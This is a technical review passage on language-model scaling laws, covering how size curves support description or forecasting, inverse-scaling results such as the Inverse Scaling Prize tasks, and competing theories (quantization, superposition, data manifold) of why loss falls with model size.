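A curve of behaviour against model size can support a description of the models on it, a guess about a model between them in size, a forecast for a larger one, or an argument about what causes the change. Each use needs stronger evidence than the one before. The table lists them in that order, using the references given by Llama models as the example. The models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters got 30%, 63% and 72% of their references fully right.

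| Claim | Example | Evidence needed | Does a size curve supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The 70-billion-parameter model gets 63% right | Enough questions and sound scoring | Yes |
| Interpolation | A 30-billion-parameter Llama would get about 50% right | A smooth trend, and a new model made in the same way | Usually, within one family |
| Forecast | A model with 4 trillion parameters would get 84% right | Earlier forecasts of the same kind that came true | Only if someone has tested it on held-out larger models |
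| Size causes the change | Adding parameters raised the score | Models that differ only in size, each properly tuned, with several seeds | Only if someone trained the models for this purpose |
| An internal process causes the change | Larger models do better because their stored facts interfere less | Measurements of that process in each model, and interventions on it | No |

With 240 references per model, a score of 63% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the gap between the two larger models is roughly twice its own standard error. The estimate for a 30-billion-parameter model comes from a straight line between its neighbours on a logarithmic scale.

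The forecast is much less secure, because three models are too few to show which curve is correct. A straight line fitted to all three predicts that a model with 4 trillion parameters would get 101% of its references right. A line through the two larger models predicts 84%, and a curve that keeps flattening would predict less.

The claims are ordered by how much evidence each needs, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. Knowing the cause is neither necessary nor sufficient for making a successful forecast.

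### Forecasting scores

Developers can forecast loss fairly well, as Chinchilla showed, but they mostly want to know how a model will do on particular tasks. Researchers predict task scores from loss, training compute, small models, or scores on other benchmarks.

#### From loss

This method has two stages. Researchers predict the larger model's loss from its size and data, then convert the loss to a score with a second formula, such as

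$$y = a\,e^{cL} + b$$

where $L$ is the loss on a chosen validation text and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted separately for each task. It helps that models which reach the same loss through different combinations of size and data tend to get similar scores.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had used this kind of formula. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. The paper counted curve shapes rather than failed forecasts, so 39% is not the method's success rate.

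The choice of validation text also mattered. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text. When loss was measured on program code, the C4 models seemed much better at equal loss. Training on the code in RedPajama probably lowers a model's loss on code without teaching it much about everyday events. On another task, CoQA, changing the validation text reversed which collection looked better.

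Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. CommonsenseQA followed a clean scaling law in one group's models, but its scores changed direction in the other's. The groups had formatted the task differently and offered different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

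#### From compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the loss and predict the score directly from training compute $C$:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$Q$ is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, ten times the compute halves $-\ln Q$, which is the same as taking the square root of $Q$. A score of 0.06 then rises to 0.25, 0.50, 0.71 and 0.84 with successive tenfold increases in compute. The formula therefore gives an S-shaped curve even though it contains no threshold.

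Krajewski and colleagues at Apple made 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to the smaller budgets and predicted accuracy at budgets up to 6.7 times larger. Across 12 benchmarks the average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, two-stage forecasts had errors about three times as large as direct ones, which the researchers attribute to errors accumulating from one stage to the next. A closer fit also did not guarantee a better forecast. On the science test ARC-Challenge, one two-stage curve matched the fitted models better than one of the direct curves did but extrapolated worse.

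These results are compatible with the 39%. The Apple models shared one architecture, one training recipe and one mixture of data, and the benchmarks were popular ones that such models can learn. When the researchers trained on C4 alone, performance on code and mathematics was no better than chance. They also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing from the fit, because such low scores vary too much. So the method can extend a rise that has begun, but it can't predict from models at chance when a rise will begin. Krajewski and colleagues say they have no mechanistic account of why the formula works.

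#### From small models

Small models take little compute to train, but several researchers have found that scaling laws based on them are unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame poor tuning of hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training). They fitted a scaling law for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 random combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 they could see one, but it extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

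Small models need this search because fewer combinations of settings work well for them. The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million.

Even with good tuning, distant forecasts were unreliable. When the researchers fitted the law several times to separate samples of runs, the curves were similar near the data but had very different floors, and far from the data a forecast depends mostly on the floor. This affected their comparison of two places to put the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a transformer in a stable range. Normalising before each sublayer ("pre-norm") worked better over the sizes they tested. The extrapolated curves predicted that the alternative, "post-norm", would eventually do better if each design had its own floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead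 if both shared one.

Forecasting which of two options will do better is easier than forecasting a score. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used models with 4 to 90 million parameters to rank 25 collections of training text by how well a 1-billion-parameter model trained on each would do. They fed the small models worked solutions and counted how often the next token was among a model's top five predictions, giving common tokens more weight. This method ordered over 85% of the pairs of collections correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train the larger model.

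Patel and colleagues also used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B to predict its accuracy on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The average error was 2.4 percentage points using measures based on worked solutions, 5.9 using general loss and 5.5 using compute. But the measures based on worked solutions gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, and each error is based on a single final checkpoint. The test also extended only the length of training, not model size, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

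#### From other benchmarks

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoid training anything. They built the observational scaling laws described earlier from the benchmark scores of 77 base models in 21 families. Three components accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first alone for nearly 80%. With $S$ for a model's abilities as measured by these components, their account has two steps:

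$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{E}{1-E} \approx \beta \cdot S + \alpha$$

$E$ is the error rate on the new task. Each model family $f$ has its own $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$, which represent how efficiently the family turns compute into ability, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for every family. Researchers can therefore fit the second formula to models from many families at once, which gives them far more data points than any one family provides.

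Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a series of actions. They didn't know GPT-4's training compute, but they could start from its scores on ordinary benchmarks. They were therefore predicting one test result from others, for a model that already existed. To forecast an untrained model, they would also need the first formula, which has to be fitted to that model's own family. And if the main component of $S$ mostly tracks size, as Kearns argues, a good forecast doesn't show that the abilities in $S$ produce the new score.

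### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Any of these forecasts can fail if a trend changes direction beyond the largest model tested. The best-known examples come from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, an effect known as *inverse scaling*. The organisers received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11 (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*).

Entrants had to show results on GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to catch any task that worked only because of a quirk of GPT-3. Most of the winning trends held in a majority of the model series. Paid reviewers agreed with the winning tasks' answers on at least 98% of the examples they checked, so mislabelled answers don't explain the results. In one winning task, Memo Trap, the prompt contains an instruction to write a quotation that ends in the word "heavy", followed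 by the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to choose "fonder".

Anyone extending these curves would have predicted that the next, larger models would do even worse. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested this with Google's PaLM models, which had 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Scores kept falling on only four of the eleven tasks. On six they fell and then rose, and on one they rose throughout.

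A trend can also reverse during training. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities*, tested eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. They used the ten multiple-choice tasks from the contest and two versions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On five of these twelve tasks, including both versions of TruthfulQA, accuracy clearly fell as training went on, and it fell more in larger models. The table compares the results for the contest's tasks.

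| Task | What the model has to do | Proposed cause | PaLM, as size increases | Pythia, as training continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes | Strong prior | Falls, then rises | Falls in the largest model |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | Strong prior | Falls, then rises | Falls |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Strong prior | Falls | Falls in the two largest models |
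| Prompt Injection | Follow an order to ignore later instructions | Strong prior | Falls | Not tested |
| Modus Tollens | Conclude "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q" | Unwanted imitation | Falls, then rises | No clear pattern |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Distractor task | Falls | Falls |
| NeQA | Answer questions containing "not" | Distractor task | Falls, then rises | No clear pattern |
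| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Distractor task | Falls, then rises | No clear pattern |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that would help answer a question | Distractor task | Falls | No clear pattern |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds and not its outcome | Misleading examples | Falls, then rises | Falls |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a problem whose answer matches most of the examples but not the last | Misleading examples | Rises | Falls in the largest model |

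Each PaLM curve has only four points, so an upturn may depend on the largest model alone. The recovery was often only partial. On Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens, the 540-billion-parameter model still scored close to the smallest model or below it. The trends also changed with the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, the four falling curves became U-shaped or flat. When the example also showed its reasoning, accuracy on Modus Tollens was nearly perfect at every size.

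#### Where the proposed causes came from

McKenzie and colleagues list one "hypothesized" cause for each task in the table, based on the task and the models' answers. A "strong prior" means that text memorised in training outweighs the instructions in the prompt. This is a natural explanation for Memo Trap, because the wrong answer, "fonder", completes a famous quotation. But the evidence for it is that larger models choose "fonder" more often, which is the result it is supposed to explain. To observe the cause, researchers would have to find the mechanism inside the model that recalls the quotation, show that it grows stronger with size, and test whether weakening it restores the correct answer, "heavy".

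The proposed causes also don't predict the shape of the curve. PaLM's performance kept falling with scale on two of the four tasks under "strong prior" and recovered on the other two, and the four under "distractor task" split the same way. Michaelov and Bergen likewise found that the categories don't clearly separate the tasks that scale inversely from those that don't.

Wei and colleagues suggested that the U-shape comes from a distractor, an easier task that a model can mistake for the real one. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the distractor, and large ones ignore it and do the real task. They call this speculative and did not test it. A small calculation shows why the curve can't test it for them. Suppose each question has two options and the distractor always leads to the wrong one. A model does the real task with probability $t$. Otherwise it does the distractor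 with probability $d$, or failing that, guesses. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = t + \frac{(1-t)(1-d)}{2}$$

A small model with $t = d = 0$ scores 50%, a medium one with $t = 0.1$ and $d = 0.8$ scores 19%, and a large one with $t = 0.8$ and $d = 0.95$ scores about 80%. The account therefore reproduces the fall and rise in scores. But $t = 0$ and $d = 0.62$ also gives 19%. Because there is only one score per model and the account has two unknowns, the score doesn't show whether the medium model ever attempts the real task.

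### Inverse scaling on ordinary benchmarks

Entrants designed the contest's tasks to make larger models fail, so the results don't show how common inverse scaling is elsewhere. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for it in standard tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They gave 29,386 questions to each of 19 models from four families and compared every pair of models within a family on each category of question. They counted a case of inverse scaling when the two models had at least 20 questions in common and the smaller one got at least five more right.

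They found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of comparisons. Thirteen categories had cases in at least three of the four families, which suggests that something about the task matters. Reasoning across several images was especially affected. On the Jigsaw questions of one benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter Molmo 2 model scored 79.3% and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 58.7%.

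Many of the other cases could be due to chance. Only 133 of the 375 had a p-value below 0.05, and that was before correcting for the thousands of comparisons the researchers had selected them from. Such cases were also rarer when the models differed more in size. The smallest model in a family beat the largest by five or more questions in 9 of 666 comparisons.

Saxena and colleagues then told both models in each case to reason step by step. The smaller model kept a lead of at least five questions in 96 cases, while the result reversed in 101. The gaps would probably have shrunk somewhat under any new prompt, because the researchers had picked the cases for their large gaps under the old one. In 251 cases the smaller model became less accurate when it reasoned, so not all of the change came from the larger model improving.

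The study also shows how interpolation can fail. On questions about the mechanics of materials, the InternVL3.5 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters scored 44.8% and 51.7%. A line between them predicts 49% for the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 31.0%. All three scores are multiples of 1/29, so there were probably only 29 questions, and the prediction was off by about five. With so few questions, interpolation can fail even if the underlying trend is smooth.

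Saxena and colleagues offer several hypotheses about the causes, including regressions in particular skills, greater sensitivity to plausible wrong answers, and differences in training data. They say they can't distinguish between these hypotheses with their results.

### Size as a cause

Models with the same family name can differ in more than size. Saxena and colleagues note that the models they studied may have different vision encoders (the parts that process images), training data and post-training. Even a perfectly regular curve through such models would not show the effect of changing only the number of parameters.

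A direct test trains models that differ in nothing else. That requires a decision about data. If every model sees the same number of tokens, the curve shows the effect of extra parameters at a fixed amount of data. If every model sees 20 tokens per parameter, larger models also get more data, and the curve shows the joint effect. Krajewski and colleagues trained models at five different ratios of tokens to parameters, and so could fit separate terms for size and data:

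$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The average error was 1.8 percentage points on held-out runs, which had either the largest budgets or the most tokens per parameter. This result is better evidence about the effect of model size than a curve in which parameters and data rise together.

Hyperparameters also complicate the comparison, because settings that suit one model size may not suit another. Lourie and colleagues found in 2026 that good settings are rarer for small models, so giving every model the same settings without tuning can understate how well the small ones can perform and exaggerate the benefit of size. Each model needs its own hyperparameter search, and each size needs several runs because of the seed effects described earlier.

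A study that did all this could justify the claim that adding parameters raises the score, at least for that architecture and data, but it wouldn't show how the extra parameters do so.

### Laws before mechanisms

The table at the start of this section ranks claims about internal processes highest because they need the most evidence, not because they are the most valuable. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that simple laws of aggregate behaviour are a good place to start. They point out that Kepler's, Boyle's and Ohm's laws began as regularities in measurements, and that physicists found the deeper principles only later. They call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics". They compare it to physics and the study of models' internal mechanisms to biology, and they expect the two approaches to support each other.

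One of their examples concerns the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. Suppose the loss is $hx^2/2$, where $x$ is a weight and $h$ is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta h$. If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In experiments that trained real networks on all the data at every step, the curvature rose to about $2/\eta$ and then stayed there. Theorists later explained that training doesn't break down at that point because the overshooting moves the weights towards flatter regions. This explanation predicts measurable quantities and doesn't depend on what any component of the network does.

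The same may be true of scaling laws. Simon and colleagues say that nobody yet knows why loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. Most candidate explanations concern the structure of the data, though others involve how networks pack features together, the architecture or the training method. If the data are responsible, a list of attention heads would be the wrong kind of explanation for the loss curve.

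This argument is most convincing for loss, which averages over very many predictions. Simon and colleagues warn that most aggregate measurements don't follow a simple law. Scores on single tasks are often irregular (18 of 46 tasks were predictable), and a claim about one task may well depend on particular components.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that researchers need evidence of a change in a model's internal organisation, beyond a sudden rise in a test score, before they use the word "emergence". In the study of complex systems, the term refers to a change in how a system's parts are organised that allows a simpler description at a higher level. For example, scientists can describe a fluid's pressure and flow without tracking its molecules. If a larger model suddenly adds four-digit numbers correctly, the change would be a new form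 of organisation if the model had learned a general procedure for carrying digits, but not if it had improved slightly at each of many separate steps and exact-match scoring had created the jump.

The two positions are compatible if they apply to different claims. Researchers can use a well-tested scaling law to choose a model's size or forecast its score without a mechanistic explanation. But a curve of scores can't establish that larger models have acquired a new way of solving a problem, because that is a claim about their internals.

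Philosophers draw a related distinction between weak and strong scaling hypotheses. Roughly, the weak hypothesis is that models will keep improving as they grow, and the strong hypothesis is that growth alone is enough to produce general, human-like intelligence. Forecasts for held-out larger models directly test the weak hypothesis. The four tasks on which PaLM's scores kept falling are evidence against it if it covers every task, but not if it covers only average performance. Supporting the strong hypothesis also requires an argument that the tests measure intelligence and that nothing besides size, data and compute produced the gains.

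## Why the same trend fits several internal explanations

In the corrected Chinchilla fit, the part of the loss due to limited model size $N$ falls roughly as $N^{-1/3}$. Theorists have derived curves like this from at least three ideas of what a larger network gains: more skills, less interference between the things it represents, or a finer approximation of its data. Because each idea leads to the same kind of curve, a good fit is weak evidence for any one of them.

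### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a network learns to predict text by acquiring separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call *quanta*. They assume that a network has either learned a skill or not, that it learns the most frequently used skills first, and that the frequencies follow a power law. The share of tokens that require the $k$-th most common skill is then $p_k \propto k^{-(a+1)}$.

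Suppose each token requires one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on the token by a fixed amount $\Delta$. A network with the first $n$ skills still pays $\Delta$ on every token that requires a later one. If $E$ is the loss with every skill learned, the excess is the sum of the remaining frequencies:

$$L_n - E = \Delta\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \;\propto\; \int_n^{\infty} k^{-(a+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-a}}{a}$$

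If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to $N$ and the excess loss falls as $N^{-a}$.

With $a = 1$, the first skill covers 61% of tokens, the second 15% and the third 7%. A network with the first ten skills lacks the right one for 5.8% of tokens, and a network with the first twenty lacks it for 3.0%. Learning the eleventh skill produces a sudden improvement on the tokens that require it, but these make up only 0.5% of the text, so the average loss barely changes. Each later skill changes it even less, so the average looks smooth.

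Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that works this way. In each of its 500 subtasks, the network had to report whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The frequency of the $k$-th subtask was proportional to $k^{-1.4}$. As the networks grew from 10 to 500 neurons, their average loss fell roughly as $N^{-0.4}$, which is what the model predicts. The loss on a single subtask usually stayed high until the network reached a certain size, and then dropped.

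The results for language are less tidy. In the Pythia family, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 once Michaud and colleagues had left out the largest model, which did not fit the trend. Some tokens became predictable suddenly at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. Using terms from genetics, they call the first kind *monogenic*, meaning that they depend on one skill, and the second kind *polygenic*, meaning that they depend on many. This may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute with loss curves, because both sudden drops and gradual declines fit it.

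They also grouped token predictions by how similarly each would change the network's weights in training, and treated each group as a skill. They tentatively found that the group sizes followed a power law that matched the exponent of 0.083. However, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the same Pythia losses with a floor. This cut the squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten and nearly doubled the exponent, so the value that the group sizes had matched depended on leaving out the floor.

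The quantization model also predicts how loss falls with more data. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the rarest skill it can learn from $D$ tokens is the one for which $Dp_n$ equals that number. The excess loss then falls as $D^{-a/(a+1)}$, so the data exponent should be smaller than the size exponent $a$. The corrected Chinchilla fit has a size exponent of 0.348, which implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.366. Rarer skills might take up more parameters, which would lower the size exponent without changing the data exponent. With that extra freedom the model can match both numbers, but the match is then weaker evidence that the model is true.

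### More features than dimensions

A network represents a word or concept, called a *feature*, as a direction in its internal space. A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions, but a network can represent many more than $m$ features if their directions overlap slightly. This is called *superposition*. It causes interference, because an active feature adds a small false signal to every feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

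Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this in a toy network trained to compress a long list of feature values into $m$ numbers and reconstruct the list from them. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights. With weak superposition, the network gave each of the most common features its own direction and dropped the rest. Its loss was proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features, which is the same sum as in the quantization model, with dropped features in place of unlearned skills. The loss followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did.

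With strong superposition, the network kept every feature, and the loss came from overlaps between feature vectors. In a network of width $m$, the squares of a unit vector's $m$ components add up to 1, so if the vector points in a random direction, its squared overlap with any other unit vector averages $1/m$. The toy network's loss depends on squared overlaps, so doubling the width halves the loss from overlaps.

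This argument doesn't require any particular distribution of feature frequencies. In the experiments, the loss under strong superposition fell roughly as $1/m$ whether the frequencies declined exponentially, in a straight line or as a power law. The result does fail if the frequencies are too unequal. When the frequency of the $i$-th feature was proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, the exponent for width was about

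$$\max\{1,\; 2(\alpha-1)\}$$

so it stayed at 1 only up to $\alpha = 1.5$. Liu and colleagues can explain the two extremes, but they found the rule by observation and have not solved the toy model.

They then examined four families of real models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the language-model head, the matrix that converts a network's final vector into a score for every token. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent near 1, within the range where the toy model predicts that loss scales inversely with width. The measured loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

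The agreement on overlaps is weaker evidence than it may seem, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. A model could pass this test even if interference contributed little to its loss. The fitted exponent is a better test, but the wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, and the toy network has no transformer layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the subject, concludes that the measurements support an interpretation of the language-model head but do not identify what makes the loss fall throughout the network.

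Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, add terms for depth and training. They argue that a transformer's layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out, so that the loss due to limited depth falls as one over the number of layers, $\ell$. Their full formula is

$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell} + \frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}}$$

where $\tau$ is training time weighted by the learning rate, and $L_0$ is the floor. They hold that the exponents are the same for all current language models, while the coefficients depend on the data and architecture. Since $N \approx 12m^2\ell$, a family whose width and depth grow in proportion has $m$ and $\ell$ both proportional to $N^{1/3}$. The two size terms then add up to a single term in $N^{-1/3}$, close to the corrected Chinchilla exponent.

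This formula fits losses from the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer model families. But in Farseer, width is exactly proportional to depth, so Liu and Gore could not estimate $c_m$ and $c_\ell$ separately. Even if their theory is right, the Farseer curve can't show how much of the improvement comes from reduced interference and how much from additional layers.

### The dimension of the data

The third account is about the shape of the data. A photograph may contain a million numbers, but realistic photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, so they lie near a surface of much lower dimension, called the *data manifold*. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) suppose that a network divides this surface into small regions and makes a simple approximation in each. Larger networks can use more regions.

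If the surface has $d$ dimensions, halving the width of every region takes $2^d$ times as many regions. A network with $N$ parameters can therefore make regions of width about $N^{-1/d}$. Within a region of width $s$, a flat approximation to a smooth curved function has an error proportional to $s^2$, and the squared error is proportional to $s^4$. This gives

$$L - E \propto N^{-4/d}$$

Bahri and colleagues tested the formula by training "student" networks on a "teacher" network's answers to inputs whose dimension they could choose. The exponents closely matched $4/d$. On standard image collections, where they had to estimate the dimension, they described the relationship as "less clear". But other experiments suggested that the inputs affect the exponent more than the task does. Merging the 100 categories of one image collection into broader ones left the exponent for data unchanged, while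 adding noise to images changed it considerably.

The manifold is less obvious for language. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that text consists of discrete tokens, which do not form an obvious continuous surface. A defender of the manifold explanation could look for the surface among the network's internal vectors, but would have to measure its dimension. Without that measurement, $d$ is just another way of writing the exponent. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 would imply about 53 dimensions, and the corrected Chinchilla exponent about 11.

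The account is also mathematically close to the other two. For simplified linear networks, Bahri and colleagues describe the data's structure as a list of components ranked by importance. If the importance of the $i$-th component is proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, the loss is approximately the summed importance of the components the network has not learned, and it falls as $N^{-a}$. The quantization model uses the same calculation, although the linear network has no all-or-nothing skills.

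"Explaining Neural Scaling Laws" also derives inverse-width scaling, without superposition. When a network is very wide relative to its data set, the variance between training runs falls as one over the width. Large language models normally have far more data than this argument assumes, so it probably doesn't explain their losses. Still, the derivation means that a width exponent of 1 is not enough to identify superposition as the cause.

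#### Percolation

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) connects the quantization and manifold accounts through percolation theory, which studies how random links join points into clusters. Brill treats possible inputs as points on a grid and links neighbouring points if the same function can handle both. When links are scarce, the points form many separate clusters, and each cluster is a skill to learn, as in the quantization account. Above a critical density of links, one giant cluster dominates, and the network must approximate a single function over it, as in the manifold account.

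Close to the critical density, the cluster sizes follow a power law without a separate assumption. For data with at least six dimensions, the size of the $k$-th largest cluster is proportional to $k^{-2}$, which corresponds to $a = 1$ in the quantization model. Each large cluster is four-dimensional, so approximating it more finely also reduces the loss on it with an exponent of $4/4 = 1$. A larger network can therefore learn new clusters or improve on old ones, and both lower the loss at about the same rate. Even if Brill's theory is true, we cannot tell from the exponent which of the two a network is mostly doing.

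Brill tested the theory on toy data sets. The theory measures a model's size in independent degrees of freedom and doesn't specify how these relate to parameters, so its predicted exponent of 1 doesn't directly contradict the much lower exponents of language models.

### Telling the accounts apart

All three accounts can produce a loss curve that falls as $N^{-1/3}$. The quantization model does if $a = 1/3$, so that skill frequencies fall as $k^{-4/3}$. The superposition account does if width and depth grow together and Liu and Gore's depth term is added, and the manifold account does if $d = 12$. The curves are then identical at every size, so measuring the loss more precisely would not distinguish the accounts. They do make different predictions about other measurements.

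| Account | What a larger model gains | How the excess loss falls | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | More skills, most used first | $N^{-a}$, if skill frequencies fall as $k^{-(a+1)}$ | The exponent changes with the frequencies of skills in the training data, and skills appear one at a time |
| Strong superposition | Less interference between features | $1/m$, where $m$ is the width | The exponent stays the same when feature frequencies change moderately, and reducing overlaps at a fixed size lowers the loss |
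| Data manifold | A finer approximation of the same function | $N^{-4/d}$ | The exponent follows a separately measured dimension $d$, and improvement is gradual in every region |

Researchers can test such predictions by controlling the training data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. Neither the frequencies of the points nor the steps between them followed a power law. The loss still followed one, with an exponent of about 1.0 for model size and 0.75 for data, and power laws fitted it better than exponential curves did. A power law in the loss is therefore not evidence of the power law in the data that the quantization model requires.

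Barkeshli and colleagues then made the training data gradually more like language. The average exponent for model size was 0.98 for sequences based only on which token tends to follow which, 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer and 0.50 for text generated by a two-layer one. This dependence on the data is some evidence against the view that exponents are universal, although Liu and Gore limit their claim to data in which the next token is usually fairly predictable, and it is less predictable in the simplest of these sequences. The training method also seemed to affect the exponent. On real text, two-layer transformers had an average exponent of about 0.35 with the standard method and 0.5 with one that adjusts initial weights and learning rates to a network's width. The two sets of runs also differed in other settings, and they call the evidence preliminary.

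Predicting an exponent before fitting the loss is a harder test than matching it afterwards. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data-scaling exponent from two properties of a text collection: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as context grows. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it closely matched the losses of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained on two very different collections.

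This supports a theory better than a fitted curve does, but it covers only models limited by data, so it doesn't show what extra parameters do. Liu and Gore add that language statistics predict exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, which match early training, but the loss later falls with an exponent near 1/3. They suggest that each theory may be right for a different stage of training.

Network shape offers another test. If loss depends only on the number of skills and each skill takes up the same number of parameters, two networks with equal $N$ should have equal losses whatever their shape. In Liu and Gore's formula, loss also depends on shape, and their fit to Chinchilla puts the best width at about 64 times the number of layers. Kaplan and colleagues compared a 6-layer and a 48-layer network, with width-to-depth ratios of roughly 700 and 30. With the Chinchilla coefficients, the formula's size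 terms would be about 1.8 times as large for the 6-layer network as for the 48-layer one, a gap of roughly a quarter of a nat. Kaplan and colleagues measured a gap of less than 0.1 nats.

Liu and Gore suggest that earlier studies found little effect of shape because their networks were near the optimum, but the 6-layer network was far from it. The comparison is rough, since the coefficients come from a different model family and the formula may not hold for so few layers. Varying width and depth separately within one family would be a better test and would take little compute at small sizes.

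### What follows for a single behaviour

Theorists built these accounts to explain average loss. A curve for one behaviour is usually noisier, and even more competing explanations can fit it.

The Llama models' references are a good example. To give a real reference, a model must have stored the paper, have a procedure that finds it, and avoid confusing it with similar papers. Let $s$ be the share of suitable papers the model has stored, $g$ the share of those that its procedure can find, and $u$ the share of those that survive interference. Then

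$$\text{score} = s \times g \times u$$

The scores were 30%, 63% and 72%. If $g \times u$ is 0.9 in all three models, $s$ must rise from 33% to 70% and then 80%, and the larger models do better because they store more. If $s \times u$ is 0.9 throughout, $g$ must rise through the same values, and the larger models do better because they have a better algorithm. If $s \times g$ is constant, the improvement comes entirely from less interference. Each version reproduces the scores exactly, as do countless mixtures of the three. Smith and colleagues' interference formula would describe growth in storage equally well.

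A sudden jump in performance can also fit more than one explanation. In the quantization model, a behaviour that depends on one skill appears abruptly. Smoothly falling interference can also produce a jump, because the answer switches from wrong to right once the error it causes is smaller than the correct token's lead over the next-best token.

Testing more model sizes doesn't settle which internal explanation is correct, because each new model adds one score and three unknowns. Calderon and colleagues could begin to separate storage from access in Gemma because they also changed the prompt.

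## Testing explanations by changing the task or splitting it into steps

Researchers can test rival explanations before they trace any circuit. They can change the proposed cause of a trend and see whether the trend changes, or they can split a behaviour into steps and plot each step against model size.

### Changing the suspected cause

If larger models fail at a task because of some condition, removing that condition should help them more than it helps smaller models, and more than an unrelated change to the prompt would. Researchers can test this prediction using only the models' outputs, so the test also works on commercial models.

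Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, applied it to inverse scaling on five ordinary benchmarks. Hakim gave 1,485 problems to 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, then compared the average accuracy of small models (up to 10 billion parameters) and large ones (at least 70 billion) on each problem. The small models led by more than 5 percentage points on 115 problems (7.7%), and their average lead on these was 28.4 points.

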